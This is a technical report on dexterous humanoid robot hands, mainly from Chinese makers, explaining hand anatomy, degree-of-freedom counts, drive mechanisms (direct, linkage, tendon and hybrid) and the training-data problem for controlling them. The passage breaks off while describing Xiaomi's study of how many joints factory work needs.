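# Dexterous robotic hands for humanoid robots: the Chinese effort to build them and make them useful

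## What the July 2026 reports said, and what a dexterous hand is

A dexterous robotic hand has several fingers and enough separately driven joints to move an object within its grasp, as a person does when turning a pen or working the cap off a tube. Such hands matter most for humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like people. Pei (2026) explains in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* that this is because people designed tools, containers, cables and keyboards around five fingers, an opposable thumb and a sense of touch, so a robot with similar features could use them as they are.

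On 6 July 2026 the Guardian published a report on Chinese companies trying to build dexterous hands, and outlets in several countries took it up within the week. In Greece, *Η Κίνα κυνηγά το πιο δύσκολο όνειρο της ρομποτικής* (Σγούρδου, 2026) called hands the biggest obstacle for humanoids and said China wants to be the first country to overcome it. In Russia, *Роботы научились танцевать, но не могут застегнуть рубашку* (Antipov, 2026) said robots can dance well but can't button a shirt. In Poland, *Słaby punkt robotów namierzony. Wszyscy patrzą na głowę, a chodzi o dłonie* (Spider's Web, 2026) added handling eggs, shoelaces and grocery bags to the tasks robots can't manage, and attributed the problem to training data and touch as well as motors.

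Most of the coverage concerns two firms, LinkerBot, which makes about 5,000 hands a month, and Wuji Technology of Shenzhen, which makes hands and a sensor glove for recording how people use theirs. According to the English summary in Humanoid.guide's *China’s humanoid robot hands race targets useful manipulation*, LinkerBot's founder, Zhou Yong, says that making a hand is "one hundred times more difficult" than making a humanoid, because a hand has ten times the dexterity of other body parts in a tenth of the volume. The figure of one hundred appears to be the product of those two numbers. Zhou is promoting his own product, but the space constraint he describes is real. A designer has a whole thigh to house the motor for one knee, but only the width of a finger for three joints. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing its own humanoid, said in 2025 that hands accounted for most of the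 engineering difficulty of the whole robot.

Engineers are now solving the problem of building the hands, in the view of Nathan Lepora, a robotics professor at Bristol University whom the Guardian interviewed, but nobody knows how to control them. If he is right, the industry has already overcome a good part of Zhou's hundredfold difficulty, and the firms that make the best mechanisms will not necessarily have the most useful hands.

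Wuji's founder, Pan Yunzhe, agrees with Lepora on this, although Pan also sells hardware. Pan named two data problems, capturing how a person moves and capturing what the person is touching or feeling, and called both "super complicated and not solved yet". According to Antipov, Pan considers the second the hardest task in the industry. Language model developers could start with the enormous amount of text on the internet. No similar stock of data exists for finger movements, let alone for the forces and sensations that go with them, so companies have to record their own. One way is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance while a computer logs every movement. Collecting data this way can take hundreds of hours even for a task like packing a bag of groceries, according to Humanoid.guide.

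Some of the coverage was more enthusiastic than the people featured in it. Antipov reports that several Chinese companies claim to be close to a fully mobile hand, but adds that most of the laundry, cooking and haircutting has so far appeared only in promotional videos. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, concluded in September 2025 that true multipurpose humanoids were still far off.

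### The hand that engineers are copying

The human hand has 27 bones: eight small ones at the wrist, five in the palm and 14 in the fingers and thumb. Engineers describe how a hand can move by counting its degrees of freedom (DoF), the independent ways its joints can move. A finger's two outer joints are hinges with one DoF each. The knuckle, where the finger meets the palm, has two because it bends and also swings from side to side. *Design and Control of a Tendon-Driven Robotic Finger* therefore gives each finger four DoF and the thumb five, including two at its base near the wrist, for a total of 21.

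Other counts differ a little. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, put the most complete models of the hand at 20 to 25 DoF, and some modellers add movements for the palm and wrist. Muscle counts also vary. *The Latest Research Progress on Bionic Artificial Hands* gives 37, and *Decoding of human hand actions to handle missing limbs in neuroprosthetics* gives 39. Many of the strongest muscles are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through long tendons, while smaller ones in the palm spread the fingers and make fine adjustments.

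The thumb can swing across the palm until its tip meets the tip of the little finger, a movement anatomists call opposition. Without opposition, the fingers can hook an object or squeeze it against the palm but cannot pinch it between two fingertips.

*Decoding of human hand actions* explains that in ordinary life a hand uses only a small subset of the postures its skeleton permits, because some muscles cross several joints and neither the muscles nor the nerves allow fully isolated movement. This gives designers of robot hands some justification for linking joints so that they move together.

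Touch is harder to imitate. In their review *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, Corniani and Saal (2020) report that about 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of each hand, a figure that goes back to measurements from 1979. The fibres fall into four types. Fast-adapting fibres respond only while the skin is moving, and slowly adapting ones also respond to steady pressure or stretch.

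| Fibre type | Share of the hand's touch fibres | Fibres per cm² at the end of the finger | Fibres per cm² in the palm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-adapting, near the surface | 43% | 141 | 25 |
| Slowly adapting, near the surface | 25% | 70 | 10 |
| Slowly adapting, deeper | 19% | about 12 | about 12 |
| Fast-adapting, deeper | up to 13% | about 25 | about 10 |

The largest group of fibres signals change, and these fibres are concentrated in the fingertips. This suits them to holding things. An object doesn't slip as long as the load on it (such as its weight) is less than the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which is low for slippery surfaces. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation* gives the condition as F_L < µF_G. With a coefficient of 0.5, the grip force must be more than twice the load. If the surface gets wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25,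 the grip force must be more than four times the load. A hand that always squeezed as hard as possible would break an egg.

People avoid this by feeling the friction. In *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski (2022) filmed how fingertip skin deforms in the first moments of a slide and found that a few dominant patterns are enough to predict that an object is about to slip, whatever the friction. The nervous system reacts in under 200 milliseconds. When an anaesthetic or an injury removes this feeling, people do much worse at even the simplest manual tasks, according to *Biomechanics of the finger pad in response to torsion*, although their muscles and joints work as well as before. A robot hand with excellent motors but no sense of touch has much the same problem.

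### Grippers, hands and the counting of joints

Most robots at work today have a parallel gripper instead of fingers. It has two jaws that open and close, with a single degree of freedom. Weinberg, Shirizly and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation*, credit its spread to simplicity, durability and low cost, and note that it can precisely grasp almost any object of about its own size. Few alternatives work better for moving parts from a tray to a machine.

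A robot with a two-jaw gripper can pick up a screwdriver by the blade, but it cannot shift its grip to the handle using the jaws alone. It usually has to put the tool down and pick it up again, which takes time and needs a clear surface. The arm can also turn the tool by pushing it against a table edge, or toss it and catch it, at some risk of dropping it.

In-hand manipulation means moving an object within the grasp without setting it down. Weinberg and colleagues list several ways to do it. The fingers can roll the object between them, let it pivot around the point where they pinch it, or let it slide a controlled distance. In finger gaiting, some fingers hold on while others let go and take a new position, as legs take turns in walking. Finger gaiting needs the most joints, because the fingers still holding the object must keep it stable by themselves.

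The test tasks in *FACT* (2026), a model for transferring human skills to robot hands, show what a dexterous hand can do that a two-jaw gripper cannot. In one, the robot picks up a toy shovel, then a toy hammer, then a ping-pong ball, all with the same hand and without letting go of anything. A gripper that opened for the hammer would drop the shovel. In another, the robot holds a test tube in one hand and unscrews its cap with the thumb and index finger of the other. Plenty of useful work requires less dexterity, so the case for dexterous hands depends on harder tasks like these. Welte and Rayyes consider a simple hand with few motors generally sufficient for picking up household objects and putting them down.

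Makers advertise their hands by DoF, but buyers have to be careful because there are two ways to count it. Total DoF covers every joint movement, while active DoF excludes movements that merely follow another joint and can't be driven independently. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a British research hand, has 24 total and 20 active DoF. According to *A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* (2022), the last two joints in each of its four fingers share one drive, so the outer joint moves when its neighbour reaches the end of its travel. The gap is much wider for some of the commercial hands listed by Welte and Rayyes. A popular model by the Chinese firm Inspire has 12 total and 6 active DoF, and the Italian qb SoftHand2 has 19 and 2.

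Vendors can honestly quote either number, but Pei observes that they mix the conventions. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes one hand launched in July 2026 as having "47 degrees of mobility", 42 independent degrees of freedom and 21 joint actuators. Twenty-one actuators can drive 42 movements independently only if each contains more than one motor or can switch between joints.

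### Buttoning a shirt

Current robots usually control these joints with a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses into movement commands. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images, joint angles and, if the hand has touch sensors, their readings, and outputs a target for each active joint. Developers train policies by trial and error in simulation, by having them imitate recorded demonstrations, or by adapting a large model already trained on images and text. The policy outputs one number for a gripper, which sets how far it opens, but twenty or so for a dexterous hand. Welte and Rayyes warn that the need for training data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

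Buttoning a shirt shows what a hand with those numbers has to do. The robot's cameras first have to find a button about a centimetre wide and a slit in the opposite edge of the cloth, both of which move as soon as a finger touches the cloth. The left thumb and index finger hold the cloth beside the slit, and the tips of the right thumb and index finger pinch the button by its rim. If the fingertips are off by a few millimetres, they grip the shirt and miss the button.

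From this point the cameras are of little help, because the fingers cover the button. The right hand pivots the button slightly between two fingertips until its rim points at the slit, while the thread tugs it back. Then the hand pushes. The rim meets resistance whether it has entered the slit or caught on the cloth next to it. The two cases differ in the direction of the force on the fingertips and in whether the button creeps forward. Before the button twists out of the pinch, the policy has to choose between pushing harder, shifting sideways and backing off.

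When the button is halfway through, the left thumb must leave the cloth and catch the emerging rim while the right fingertip keeps pushing from behind. The right hand can let go only after the thumb has caught the rim. If it lets go too early, the button slips back and the hands have to start again. A light tug at the end confirms that the button holds.

A person does this in a few seconds, often without looking. Many of the hands now on sale have the motors for it. But a video of somebody buttoning a shirt shows only part of the fingers' paths, because the fingers hide one another, and it records none of the forces. These are the two gaps Pan described.

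### Earlier hands, and the turn of 2026

In the late 1990s, NASA built a hand with this many joints for Robonaut, a robot torso intended to work with astronauts' tools. All 14 of the hand's motors were in the forearm. The hand of its successor, Robonaut 2, had a more mobile thumb and was more durable. According to Pei, its forearm held 16 motors for the fingers and two for the wrist, and braided tendons moved the hand's 12 DoF. Because a tendon can pull but not push, each of the main fingers had one more tendon than it had movements to control. The hand could press with a force of about 2.25 kilograms at a fingertip and carry more than 9 kilograms. NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Hand Technologies* describes it as self-contained, as compact as a human hand and strong enough for human tools. Pei regards the Robonaut 2 hand as the template for today's humanoid hands with motors in the forearm.

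The Shadow hand also uses tendons, and it introduced many laboratories to dexterous manipulation. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI had one solve a Rubik's Cube entirely within its grasp, which Welte and Rayyes still cite as an impressive demonstration. But it was not a factory product. It weighs 4.3 kilograms and costs more than $100,000, and *A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* uses it as its example of a complex, fragile hand.

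When companies began to put humanoids to work, they mostly fitted them with much simpler hands. Six small motors push and pull rigid bars inside the hand, typically one motor to curl each finger and two for the thumb, and the other joints follow. Such hands are strong, durable and cheap, and Pei finds that they dominate early humanoid deployments. However, the fingers hardly spread and the joints of a finger cannot move separately, which rules out much in-hand manipulation. These limits mattered little for robots whose main task was to walk on stage and wave, or to carry a box.

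The public first paid attention to walking. Antipov dates the surge of interest in China to early 2025, when humanoids by the firm Unitree performed on a New Year television show. By 2026 Chinese makers could supply robots in quantity; Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Barclays that they accounted for around 85% of the world's humanoids in 2025. One customer in Beijing tried a cleaning service with a robot that sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags. The robot came with a human cleaner, and the customer found it not very efficient and too bulky for a small home. Legs or wheels can bring a robot to an object, but Spider's Web argues that most useful tasks then start with a grasp.

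Pei says three obstacles also eased on the supply side between 2024 and 2026: the price of hands with more than 20 active DoF fell to a small fraction of the Shadow hand's, developers started recording human hands directly instead of steering robots, and makers of general robot models began applying them to hands with many joints. A company that wanted to offer more than a six-motor hand no longer had to invent everything itself.

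At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the organisers' preview listed "AI dextrous hands" as a major new product category for the first time, and Gasgoo counted more than 20 companies showing them. Visitors kept asking exhibitors about degrees of freedom, touch sensing and price. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, Liao (2026), in *China's dexterous-hand makers take center stage*, saw attention move from walking, the main focus of earlier years, to what robots carry at the ends of their arms. Because exhibitors choose what to show, these displays are better evidence of where companies are investing than of what their hands can do in a day's work. The state news agency Xinhua showed hands making coffee and sensing a feather on the palm in *From robotic arms to dexterous hands* (2026), but even it called reliability and usefulness beyond the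 show floor the real challenge ahead.

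## How motors move the fingers

Electric motors small enough to fit in a hand spin fast but produce little force, while a finger has to move fairly slowly and press hard. Every hand therefore needs a mechanism between the motor and the fingertip that trades speed for force. Direct drive gives each joint its own small motor and gearbox, in the finger or the palm. Linkage drive carries the motion through rigid bars, and one motor can move several joints together. Tendon drive uses cables that run to the fingers from motors usually in the forearm. Hybrid hands combine two or more of these drives.

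### Torque, gearing and backdrivability

Torque is turning force, in units of newton-metres (Nm). A gearbox multiplies the motor's torque by its gear ratio N, the number of turns the motor makes for one turn of the joint, and friction in the gears takes a share of the result:

joint torque = motor torque × N × efficiency

fingertip force = joint torque ÷ distance from joint to fingertip

Suppose a motor produces 5 millinewton-metres (mNm), about the torque of a 50-gram weight hanging from a lever one centimetre long. With a gear ratio of 200:1 and an efficiency of 60%, the joint gets 0.005 × 200 × 0.6 = 0.6 Nm. If the fingertip is 9 cm from the joint, it presses with 0.6 ÷ 0.09, or about 6.7 newtons (N), enough to hold up 680 grams. At 30,000 revolutions per minute, the motor still turns the joint through a right angle in a tenth of a second, which is faster than the finger needs to move.

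Doubling the gear ratio would double the fingertip force, but outside forces would then hardly be able to move the joint. A joint is backdrivable if a push on the finger can turn it, along with its gears and motor. A backdrivable finger yields when it hits a table edge. With a high gear ratio, even a little friction in the motor prevents this. At a ratio of 200:1, a push must supply 0.04 Nm at the joint to overcome 0.2 mNm of motor friction. That takes about 0.4 N at the fingertip, and friction in the gears adds to it.

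Inertia, the resistance to a change of speed, grows faster still. When the joint speeds up, the motor's rotor has to speed up N times as much, which takes N times the torque at the motor. Seen from the joint, the gearbox multiplies that torque by N again:

reflected inertia = N² × rotor inertia

Gearing multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio, or 40,000 at 200:1. A motor about as thick as a pencil might plausibly have a rotor inertia of 2 × 10⁻⁹ kg·m², which becomes 8 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m² at the joint. A 30-gram finger has roughly the same inertia around its own knuckle, so the rotor roughly doubles the finger's effective inertia in a collision. At 20:1 the rotor would add only 1%, but the fingertip force would fall to 0.67 N.

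### Direct drive

A direct-drive joint strictly has no gearbox, but hand makers use the term for almost any hand with a separate motor at each joint. *宇树科技发布 Dex5-S 灵巧手* (杨, 2026) reports that Unitree's Dex5-S hand, launched in September 2026, has both 22 direct-drive motors and precision miniature gearboxes. "Quasi-direct drive" usually means a low gear ratio.

According to the reseller MYBOTSHOP, the Wuji Hand has brushless motors inside its finger segments and four independent joints in each finger. The motor turns the joint through gears, and the segment beyond the joint presses on the object. The joint angle is the motor angle divided by the gear ratio. Pei values this simple relation because it makes the hand easier to simulate accurately, so a policy trained in simulation carries over better to the real hand.

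Makers also advertise backdrivability. Unitree says on its page for an older hand, the Dex5-1, that backdrivable joints eliminate "stiff hands" and make reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) more convenient. All 22 joints of the Dex5-S are backdrivable, according to 每日经济新闻's *宇树科技发布Dex5-S灵巧手，3.99万元起* (2026). BrainCo's Revo 3 has 21 such joints. eHangzhou's *BrainCo releases Revo 3 dexterous hand* (2026) describes a controller that runs at 500 cycles a second and can hold a joint in position, make it behave like a spring or let it move freely with no torque. A spring-like joint helps when pushing a button through a slit, because a small error in position produces a small force instead of a jam. Joints can be more or less backdrivable, so a buyer learns little from the word alone.

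The most serious weakness of motors built into the hand is heat. A motor's torque is proportional to the current in its windings, but the heat it produces is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the grip force quadruples the heat. A motor holding an object still does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it draws turns into heat. Twenty motors packed into a palm and five fingers have little surface area to release it.

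The ratings of the Dex5-S fit this pattern. Unitree gives a maximum load of 2 kg but only 1 kg for continuous work, and halving the load cuts the heat to a quarter. According to 杨, the company also says that good thermal management reduces the overheating alarms that interrupt training, which suggests that such alarms are a common problem. In *Ruka-v2*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that a Wuji Hand began to limit its own power after about 40 minutes of continuous operation in internal testing. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a small direct-drive hand overheats within 30 minutes. Their own hand uses tendons, so they had a reason to look for this fault, but overheating after either interval would make a hand difficult to use for an eight-hour shift.

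The gears are also vulnerable because the shock of a fall or collision reaches their small teeth directly, and high reflected inertia makes it worse. 凤凰网's *刚刚，宇树最新灵巧手发布，3.99万元起* (2026) describes a structure in the Dex5-S that shields the gears when an extreme force hits a joint. In the launch video, the hand cuts paper with scissors and tosses and catches a lemon, which requires joints that tolerate at least small impacts.

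Direct-drive hands have become lighter despite their many motors. Unitree's Dex5-1 weighs 1,100 grams and has 16 active DoF, while the Dex5-S weighs about 620 grams and has 22. LinkerBot's O30, with 20 independently driven joints, weighs 740 grams.

### Linkage drive

The usual linkage hand has six motors, as LinkerBot's O6 does, and is the kind most early humanoids carried. In a typical design, each motor turns a screw, which moves a nut along its length, and the nut pushes a rod. The rod presses on a short lever at the base of the finger, which bends the first segment. A second bar connects the palm to the next segment, so the rest of the finger curls as the first segment bends.

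The screw provides most of the reduction that a gearbox would. If the nut advances 1 mm per turn and pushes on a lever 8 mm long, each turn of the screw bends the joint by about 7 degrees, equivalent to a gear ratio of 50:1. The ratio changes as the finger moves, because the rod meets the lever at a different angle. When the effective lever length shrinks to 4 mm, the ratio is 25:1 and the finger has half the torque.

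A hand with only six motors can use larger ones than a hand with 20. Steel bars also do not stretch noticeably. LinkerBot states a force of more than 3 kg (about 30 N) per finger for the O6, twice the fingertip force listed for the Wuji Hand.

Many screws also lock, meaning that a push on the nut cannot turn the screw. This happens when the slope of the thread is smaller than the coefficient of friction. A screw 4 mm thick that advances 1 mm per turn has a slope of 1 ÷ (π × 4), or 0.08. Greased metal sliding on metal has a coefficient of perhaps 0.15, so this screw locks. The motor can then be switched off and produces no heat while the finger holds a heavy bag. But locking also removes backdrivability, so a finger that hits a table edge stays rigid unless the designer adds a spring or a soft part.

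Coupled joints, the other drawback, limit grasping as well as in-hand manipulation. The finger can curl along only one path, set by the lengths of the bars. If the first segment touches a bottle before the outer segments do, a fully rigid linkage stops them too, so the finger touches the bottle in one place instead of wrapping around it.

These limits come from using few motors, but bars can also be used with more motors. In *DexLink Hand*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a 320-gram hand, about the size of an adult's, in which 16 motors move 20 joints. Each of the four fingers has one motor to bend the knuckle, one to bend the middle joint and one to swing the finger sideways. A pair of crossed bars makes the outermost joint bend with the middle one. The team recorded people's grasps with a motion-capture glove, then used an optimisation program to choose bar lengths that reproduce the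 path of a human fingertip.

The knuckle was harder because it moves in two directions within a small space. Earlier hands often used two motors together, turning them the same way to bend the finger and in opposite ways to swing it sideways. Wu and colleagues instead used bars whose hinges all point at a common centre. Bending the finger then has almost no effect on its sideways angle, so each motor can control one movement on its own.

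Their force tests show how much self-locking matters. The index finger pushed against a sensor with a little over 6 N in eight repeated trials. When the experimenters pulled on a finger with the motors merely holding position, it withstood about 65 N, ten times as much. The hand also held a 10 kg dumbbell. That dumbbell says much about the strength of the bars and worm gears and little about how hard the fingers can squeeze. (The cost is less certain than the forces. The text counts five servo motors but the parts list only four, and a fifth would take the total from $390 to $425, above the advertised limit of $400.)

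### The Torch-Hand

In October 2026, a team that included several members of the DexLink team published a much stronger linkage hand, the Torch-Hand, in *A fully articulated humanoid dexterous hand with human-level joint structure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has 21 joints, five in the thumb and four in each finger, and all its motors are in the palm. The palm frame is titanium and the fingers are aluminium.

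A motor turns a screw, which moves a slider along a rail. The slider's position is

s = p × ψ ÷ 2π

where ψ is the angle through which the screw has turned, in radians, and p is the distance the slider advances in one full turn. The slider pushes a rod, and the rod turns the joint. The joint angle depends only on s and the lengths of the bars, so a controller can calculate it exactly from the motor angle, at least as long as nothing bends.

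The motion for the middle joint has to pass through the knuckle, which bends and swings. An ordinary rod would tug on the middle joint whenever the knuckle moved. Li and colleagues therefore put a universal joint, a coupling that can tilt in two directions, exactly where the knuckle's two axes cross. That point stays still during either movement, so the knuckle can move without disturbing the middle joint.

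The outermost joint has no motor. When the finger touches nothing, a set of bars makes this joint curl together with the middle joint, as in a human finger. One of the bars can shorten under load, so when an object stops the middle joint or presses on the fingertip, the last segment can bend separately to fit the surface. This is a simple remedy for the coupled-joint problem, but the motors do not control the extra movement, which depends on the object.

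The text of the Torch-Hand paper gives 21 independently actuated DoF, but its comparison table lists 16 actuators. The test data match the table, with three separately driven movements in each finger and four in the thumb. The Torch-Hand therefore has 21 DoF, of which 16 are active, the same number as in DexLink.

To measure precision, the team drove each joint to the same end position 50 times and read the fingertip's position from a dial gauge. The average error was about 0.011 mm and the largest 0.031 mm, less than half the thickness of a typical human hair. The test measured only repeatability at one position under almost no load, a condition that suits rigid bars. The team also had a finger trace circles, squares and a star with a thin rod, which stayed within a track 2 mm wide.

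In the force tests, a finger pressed on a sensor while the motor current rose to a preset limit. With the knuckle and middle joint working together, the average force ranged from 53 N for the middle finger to 65 N for the little finger, about ten times DexLink's figure. Unlike in a human hand, the little finger was the strongest, but this does no harm. When only one joint of one of the four fingers was working, the force fell by more than half as the joint bent from straight to 90 degrees, because the linkage's leverage changes with the angle. The whole hand squeezed a ball with more than 100 N, crushed an aluminium can and lifted a 40 kg dumbbell.

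Li and colleagues attribute part of that lifting capacity to self-locking screws. However, ball screws bend the four knuckles, and in these, steel balls roll between the screw and the nut. Rolling friction is so low (a coefficient of around 0.01) that ball screws do not normally lock. The other joints have ordinary sliding screws, so most of the locking probably happens there, while friction in the motors or a steady current probably holds the knuckles.

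The hand also threaded a 0.35 mm nylon line through a 0.5 mm needle eye and pulled a nail out of a board with a claw hammer. A person wearing a glove performed each task first. The team converted the recorded finger movements into joint angles, which the hand replayed as fixed commands sent 20 times a second while the arm moved through prerecorded positions. These demonstrations are good evidence that the mechanism is precise and strong, but no evidence that the hand could thread a needle that lay slightly differently. Li and colleagues leave durability for later tests.

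### Tendon drive

Another way to solve the space problem is to put the motors in the forearm. Each motor winds a cable onto a spool. The cable runs through the wrist and palm, often inside a sheath, and pulls on a small pulley or lever at the finger joint. The joint torque is the cable's tension multiplied by the pulley's radius. Fingers without motors can be slim and light, and the forearm has room for bigger motors. A motor with five times the torque needs a gear ratio of only 40:1, instead of 200:1, to produce the same fingertip force.

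Much of the tension can disappear on the way, because the cable rubs wherever it bends. The capstan equation, which also explains why a few turns of rope around a post can hold a ship, gives what is left:

T_out = T_in × e^(−μθ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the sum of all the bends, in radians. With μ = 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn (θ = π), a pull of 100 N at the motor leaves 73 N at the finger. With a full turn of bends, 53 N remains. For a joint pulley of 8 mm radius and a 9 cm finger, the full turn reduces the fingertip force from 8.9 N without friction to 4.7 N. Wider curves do not reduce the loss, because it depends only on the total angle. Bending the wrist by 60 degrees removes another 10% of the remaining tension.

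Friction also makes the force at the finger uncertain, which matters more than the force lost. It opposes the cable's movement, so the tension at the finger is lower than at the motor while the motor pulls, and higher while the motor lets the cable out. In the half-turn example, when the tension at the motor is 100 N, the tension at the finger can be anywhere from 73 N to 137 N, depending on how the cable last moved. A controller that estimates grip from motor current could therefore crush an egg or drop it.

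Cables stretch, too. A 30 cm cable that lengthens by 0.5% under load gains 1.5 mm, which is about 11 degrees of rotation at a pulley of 8 mm radius. Over time the cable also becomes permanently longer (creep), and the motor has to take up the slack before the finger moves. In a direct-drive joint, the motor's angle alone determines the joint's angle, but *A Tendon-Driven Five-Fingered Hand with Distributed Tactile Perception for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen and Qin, 2026) reports that the posture of its hand's fingers depends on how far the cable moves, its route, its initial tension and what the finger is touching.

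Researchers are addressing this with better models as well as better cables. Pei cites a neural network that predicts cable forces to within 3% of the motor's maximum. It improved a learned controller's fingertip tracking by 50% on real fingers. Some designers use stretch to their advantage. The German space agency's Awiwi hand had deliberately elastic tendons, which absorbed a blow from a 500-gram hammer. The tendons also stored energy and released it suddenly, moving the fingers at about 3,500 degrees a second, more than five times the speed of the motors alone.

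A cable can only pull, so something else has to move the joint back. Liu and colleagues use small springs for the fingers' sideways movement, which saves motors, but the motor then always works against the spring. DexRobot's DexHand021 Pro has cables pulling in both directions, so its motors can straighten a finger with force as well as bend it. Gasgoo lists 22 degrees of freedom for this hand, while *DexRobot Showcases Humanoid Dexterous Hand With 22 Degrees of Freedom* specifies that 18 of them are active. Unitree sells a simpler 365-gram tendon hand with 10 joints and two motors. One motor moves the thumb and the other moves all four fingers together, so the hand can grip things but cannot point.

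The Pantheon Hand 20, by the Chinese firm Interstellar Light Year, keeps its drive separate from the hand. The hand weighs 290 grams, presumably without the motors, which the robot still has to carry. Its maker states a grip of 500 N, about as strong as a man's. NASA's Robonaut hands and the Shadow hand already had their motors in the forearm, so any novelty in the separation, which Gasgoo calls a world first, must lie in how the two parts connect.

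Tesla also puts its motors in the forearm. According to patent analyses that Pei cites, the third-generation Optimus hand has 22 DoF, with 25 actuators in each forearm. Every cable must cross the wrist, and bending the wrist would normally lengthen some cable paths and shorten others, making the fingers curl or go slack. Tesla's patents describe a routing that limits these changes in length even when the wrist bends in two directions at once. Liu and colleagues address the same problem by passing the cables through a hole in the middle of a ball joint, close to the point around which the wrist turns.

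Tesla can put the motors in the forearm because it also builds the arm. A firm that sells hands separately has to fit them to many different robots, which is why, as Pei observes, most such hands have their motors in the palm. This makes the forearm a less natural choice for LinkerBot or Wuji than for Tesla, whatever its mechanical merits.

### Hybrid drive

A finger needs far more force to curl around a tool than to swing sideways, so hybrid hands drive the two movements differently. Large motors pull tendons to curl the fingers, while small motors or linkages in the palm spread the fingers and move the thumb across. This gives the large motors the space they need and avoids the friction and stretch of a long tendon in the finer sideways movements.

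Xiaomi's hand has 21 DoF and 26 motors, and its controller regulates the tension in the tendons. It probably has more motors than DoF because cables can only pull, so some joints need more than one motor. The car supplier Joyson Electronics combines direct drive, cables and linkages in a single palm, according to Gasgoo. Xynova's Flex 2 has powerful motors at the rear for its tendons and tiny direct-drive motors at the palm end.

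The disadvantage of hybrid hands is their complexity. A technician has to tension the cables, calibrate the geared joints separately and stock parts for both. Li and colleagues, who favour a pure linkage, argue that each connection between two kinds of drive adds some give, some calibration drift and another place to fail. Pei rates hybrids as the most complex and expensive to maintain, but sees a clear shift towards them among new products in 2026. Gasgoo's account of the Shanghai show in July only partly supports that trend, because it describes more direct-drive hands than hybrids.

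A few hands use fluid pressure instead of electric drives to move the fingers. One is the 21-DoF hand from the Canadian firm Sanctuary AI. Its miniature hydraulic valves give high force for their size, but there is a risk of leaks.

### Comparing the makers' figures

The figures below come from makers, or from press reports and patent analyses in the case of Tesla.

| Hand | Drive | DoF | Weight | Stated force or load | Source |
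| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkerBot O6 | Linkage | 6 active | — | Over 3 kg per finger | Pei |
| LinkerBot O30 | Direct | 20 active | 740 g | 30 kg rated load | Gasgoo |
| Wuji Hand | Direct | 20 active | Under 600 g | Over 15 N at the fingertip | MYBOTSHOP |
| Unitree Dex5-S | Direct | 22 active | 620 g | 2 kg, or 1 kg continuously | 杨 |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | Direct | 21 active | — | 20 N pinch | eHangzhou |
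| DexRobot DexHand021 Pro | Tendon | 22 total, 18 active | — | 50 N | Pei |
| Pantheon Hand 20 | Tendon | — | 290 g | 500 N grip | Gasgoo |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | Tendon | 22, plus wrist | — | — | Pei |
| Xiaomi | Hybrid | 21 | — | — | Pei |

Sources sometimes disagree even about the type of drive. Pei lists the Sharpa Wave, a 22-DoF hand popular with researchers, as direct drive, as do Liu and colleagues. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with two of these hands, describes the Wave as tendon-driven. Knowing where the motors are would not settle the question, because a motor in the palm can still pull a short cable. Similarly, Gasgoo lists Unitree's Dex5-1 as cable-driven, while Wu and colleagues list it as having geared motors at the joints.

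The strength figures are harder to compare because they describe different things. The O30 and the Dex5-S are both direct-drive hands with about 20 motors, and their weights differ by only 120 grams, but one is rated at 30 kg and the other at 2 kg. These ratings almost certainly come from different tests. A bag hanging from hooked fingers close to the palm acts on a short lever, and the hand's structure carries part of the weight. Holding the same load at the fingertips would take several times the torque. For Revo 3, BrainCo gives 20 N for a fingertip pinch, while Pei gives 70 N for a whole-hand grip.

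Because motors heat up, how long a hand can sustain a force matters as much as the force itself. Honda states that its research hand, which has 16 active joints, can exert up to 50 N at a fingertip and sustain it for up to 150 seconds. That is long enough to tighten a screw but not to carry a toolbox across a factory. Most of the figures in the table don't specify both where the hand applies the force and for how long.

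## How many joints a useful hand needs

A human hand has about 21 degrees of freedom, and Chinese makers now advertise robot hands with from 6 to 47. Future Human Intelligence launched the hand with 47 on 18 July 2026, around the time of the Shanghai AI conference. According to Gasgoo, the highest figure at the conference itself was 38, for the Y-Hand M2 by MoonSpring Biomimetics.

Most of the leading hands have far fewer. Pei finds them converging on 20 to 22 active DoF, with Unitree's Dex5-S, BrainCo's Revo 3 and Tesla's third Optimus hand among the examples. According to a Chinese survey of expert opinion that Pei cites, about 20 DoF are necessary for human-level dexterity and more than 40 are largely redundant.

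DoF counts vary partly because makers count differently. Some include the wrist and joints that only follow another joint. Inspire's RH524J1 has 24 DoF, but two are in the wrist, and the 25 DoF of a hand by the humanoid maker 1X also include the wrist. Counting motors instead would not help, since a hand with tendons, such as Xiaomi's, can have more motors than DoF. The Future Human Intelligence hand has 47 movements but only 21 actuators. If each actuator drives one movement, the hand has 21 active DoF, the same as Revo 3. Some of its extra mobility is probably real, though, since Gasgoo reports that each finger can rotate through 360 degrees, which no human finger can do.

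Every additional active joint needs a motor, a transmission and sensors. It adds weight and heat, and is one more thing that can break. Makers therefore have good reason to find out at what point adding joints stops making a hand more useful.

### Xiaomi's factory study

Xiaomi, which makes phones, electric cars and robots, studied work in its own car plant to find out how many joints a hand needs, and published the results on 27 October 2026. Gasgoo's *Opting Out of the Degrees of Freedom Race* (2026) describes the method. The team chose 16 work sections with 2,579 standard operating procedures, each setting out how to do one job. It then used several cameras and motion capture to record workers carrying out 1,827 of them (70.8%).

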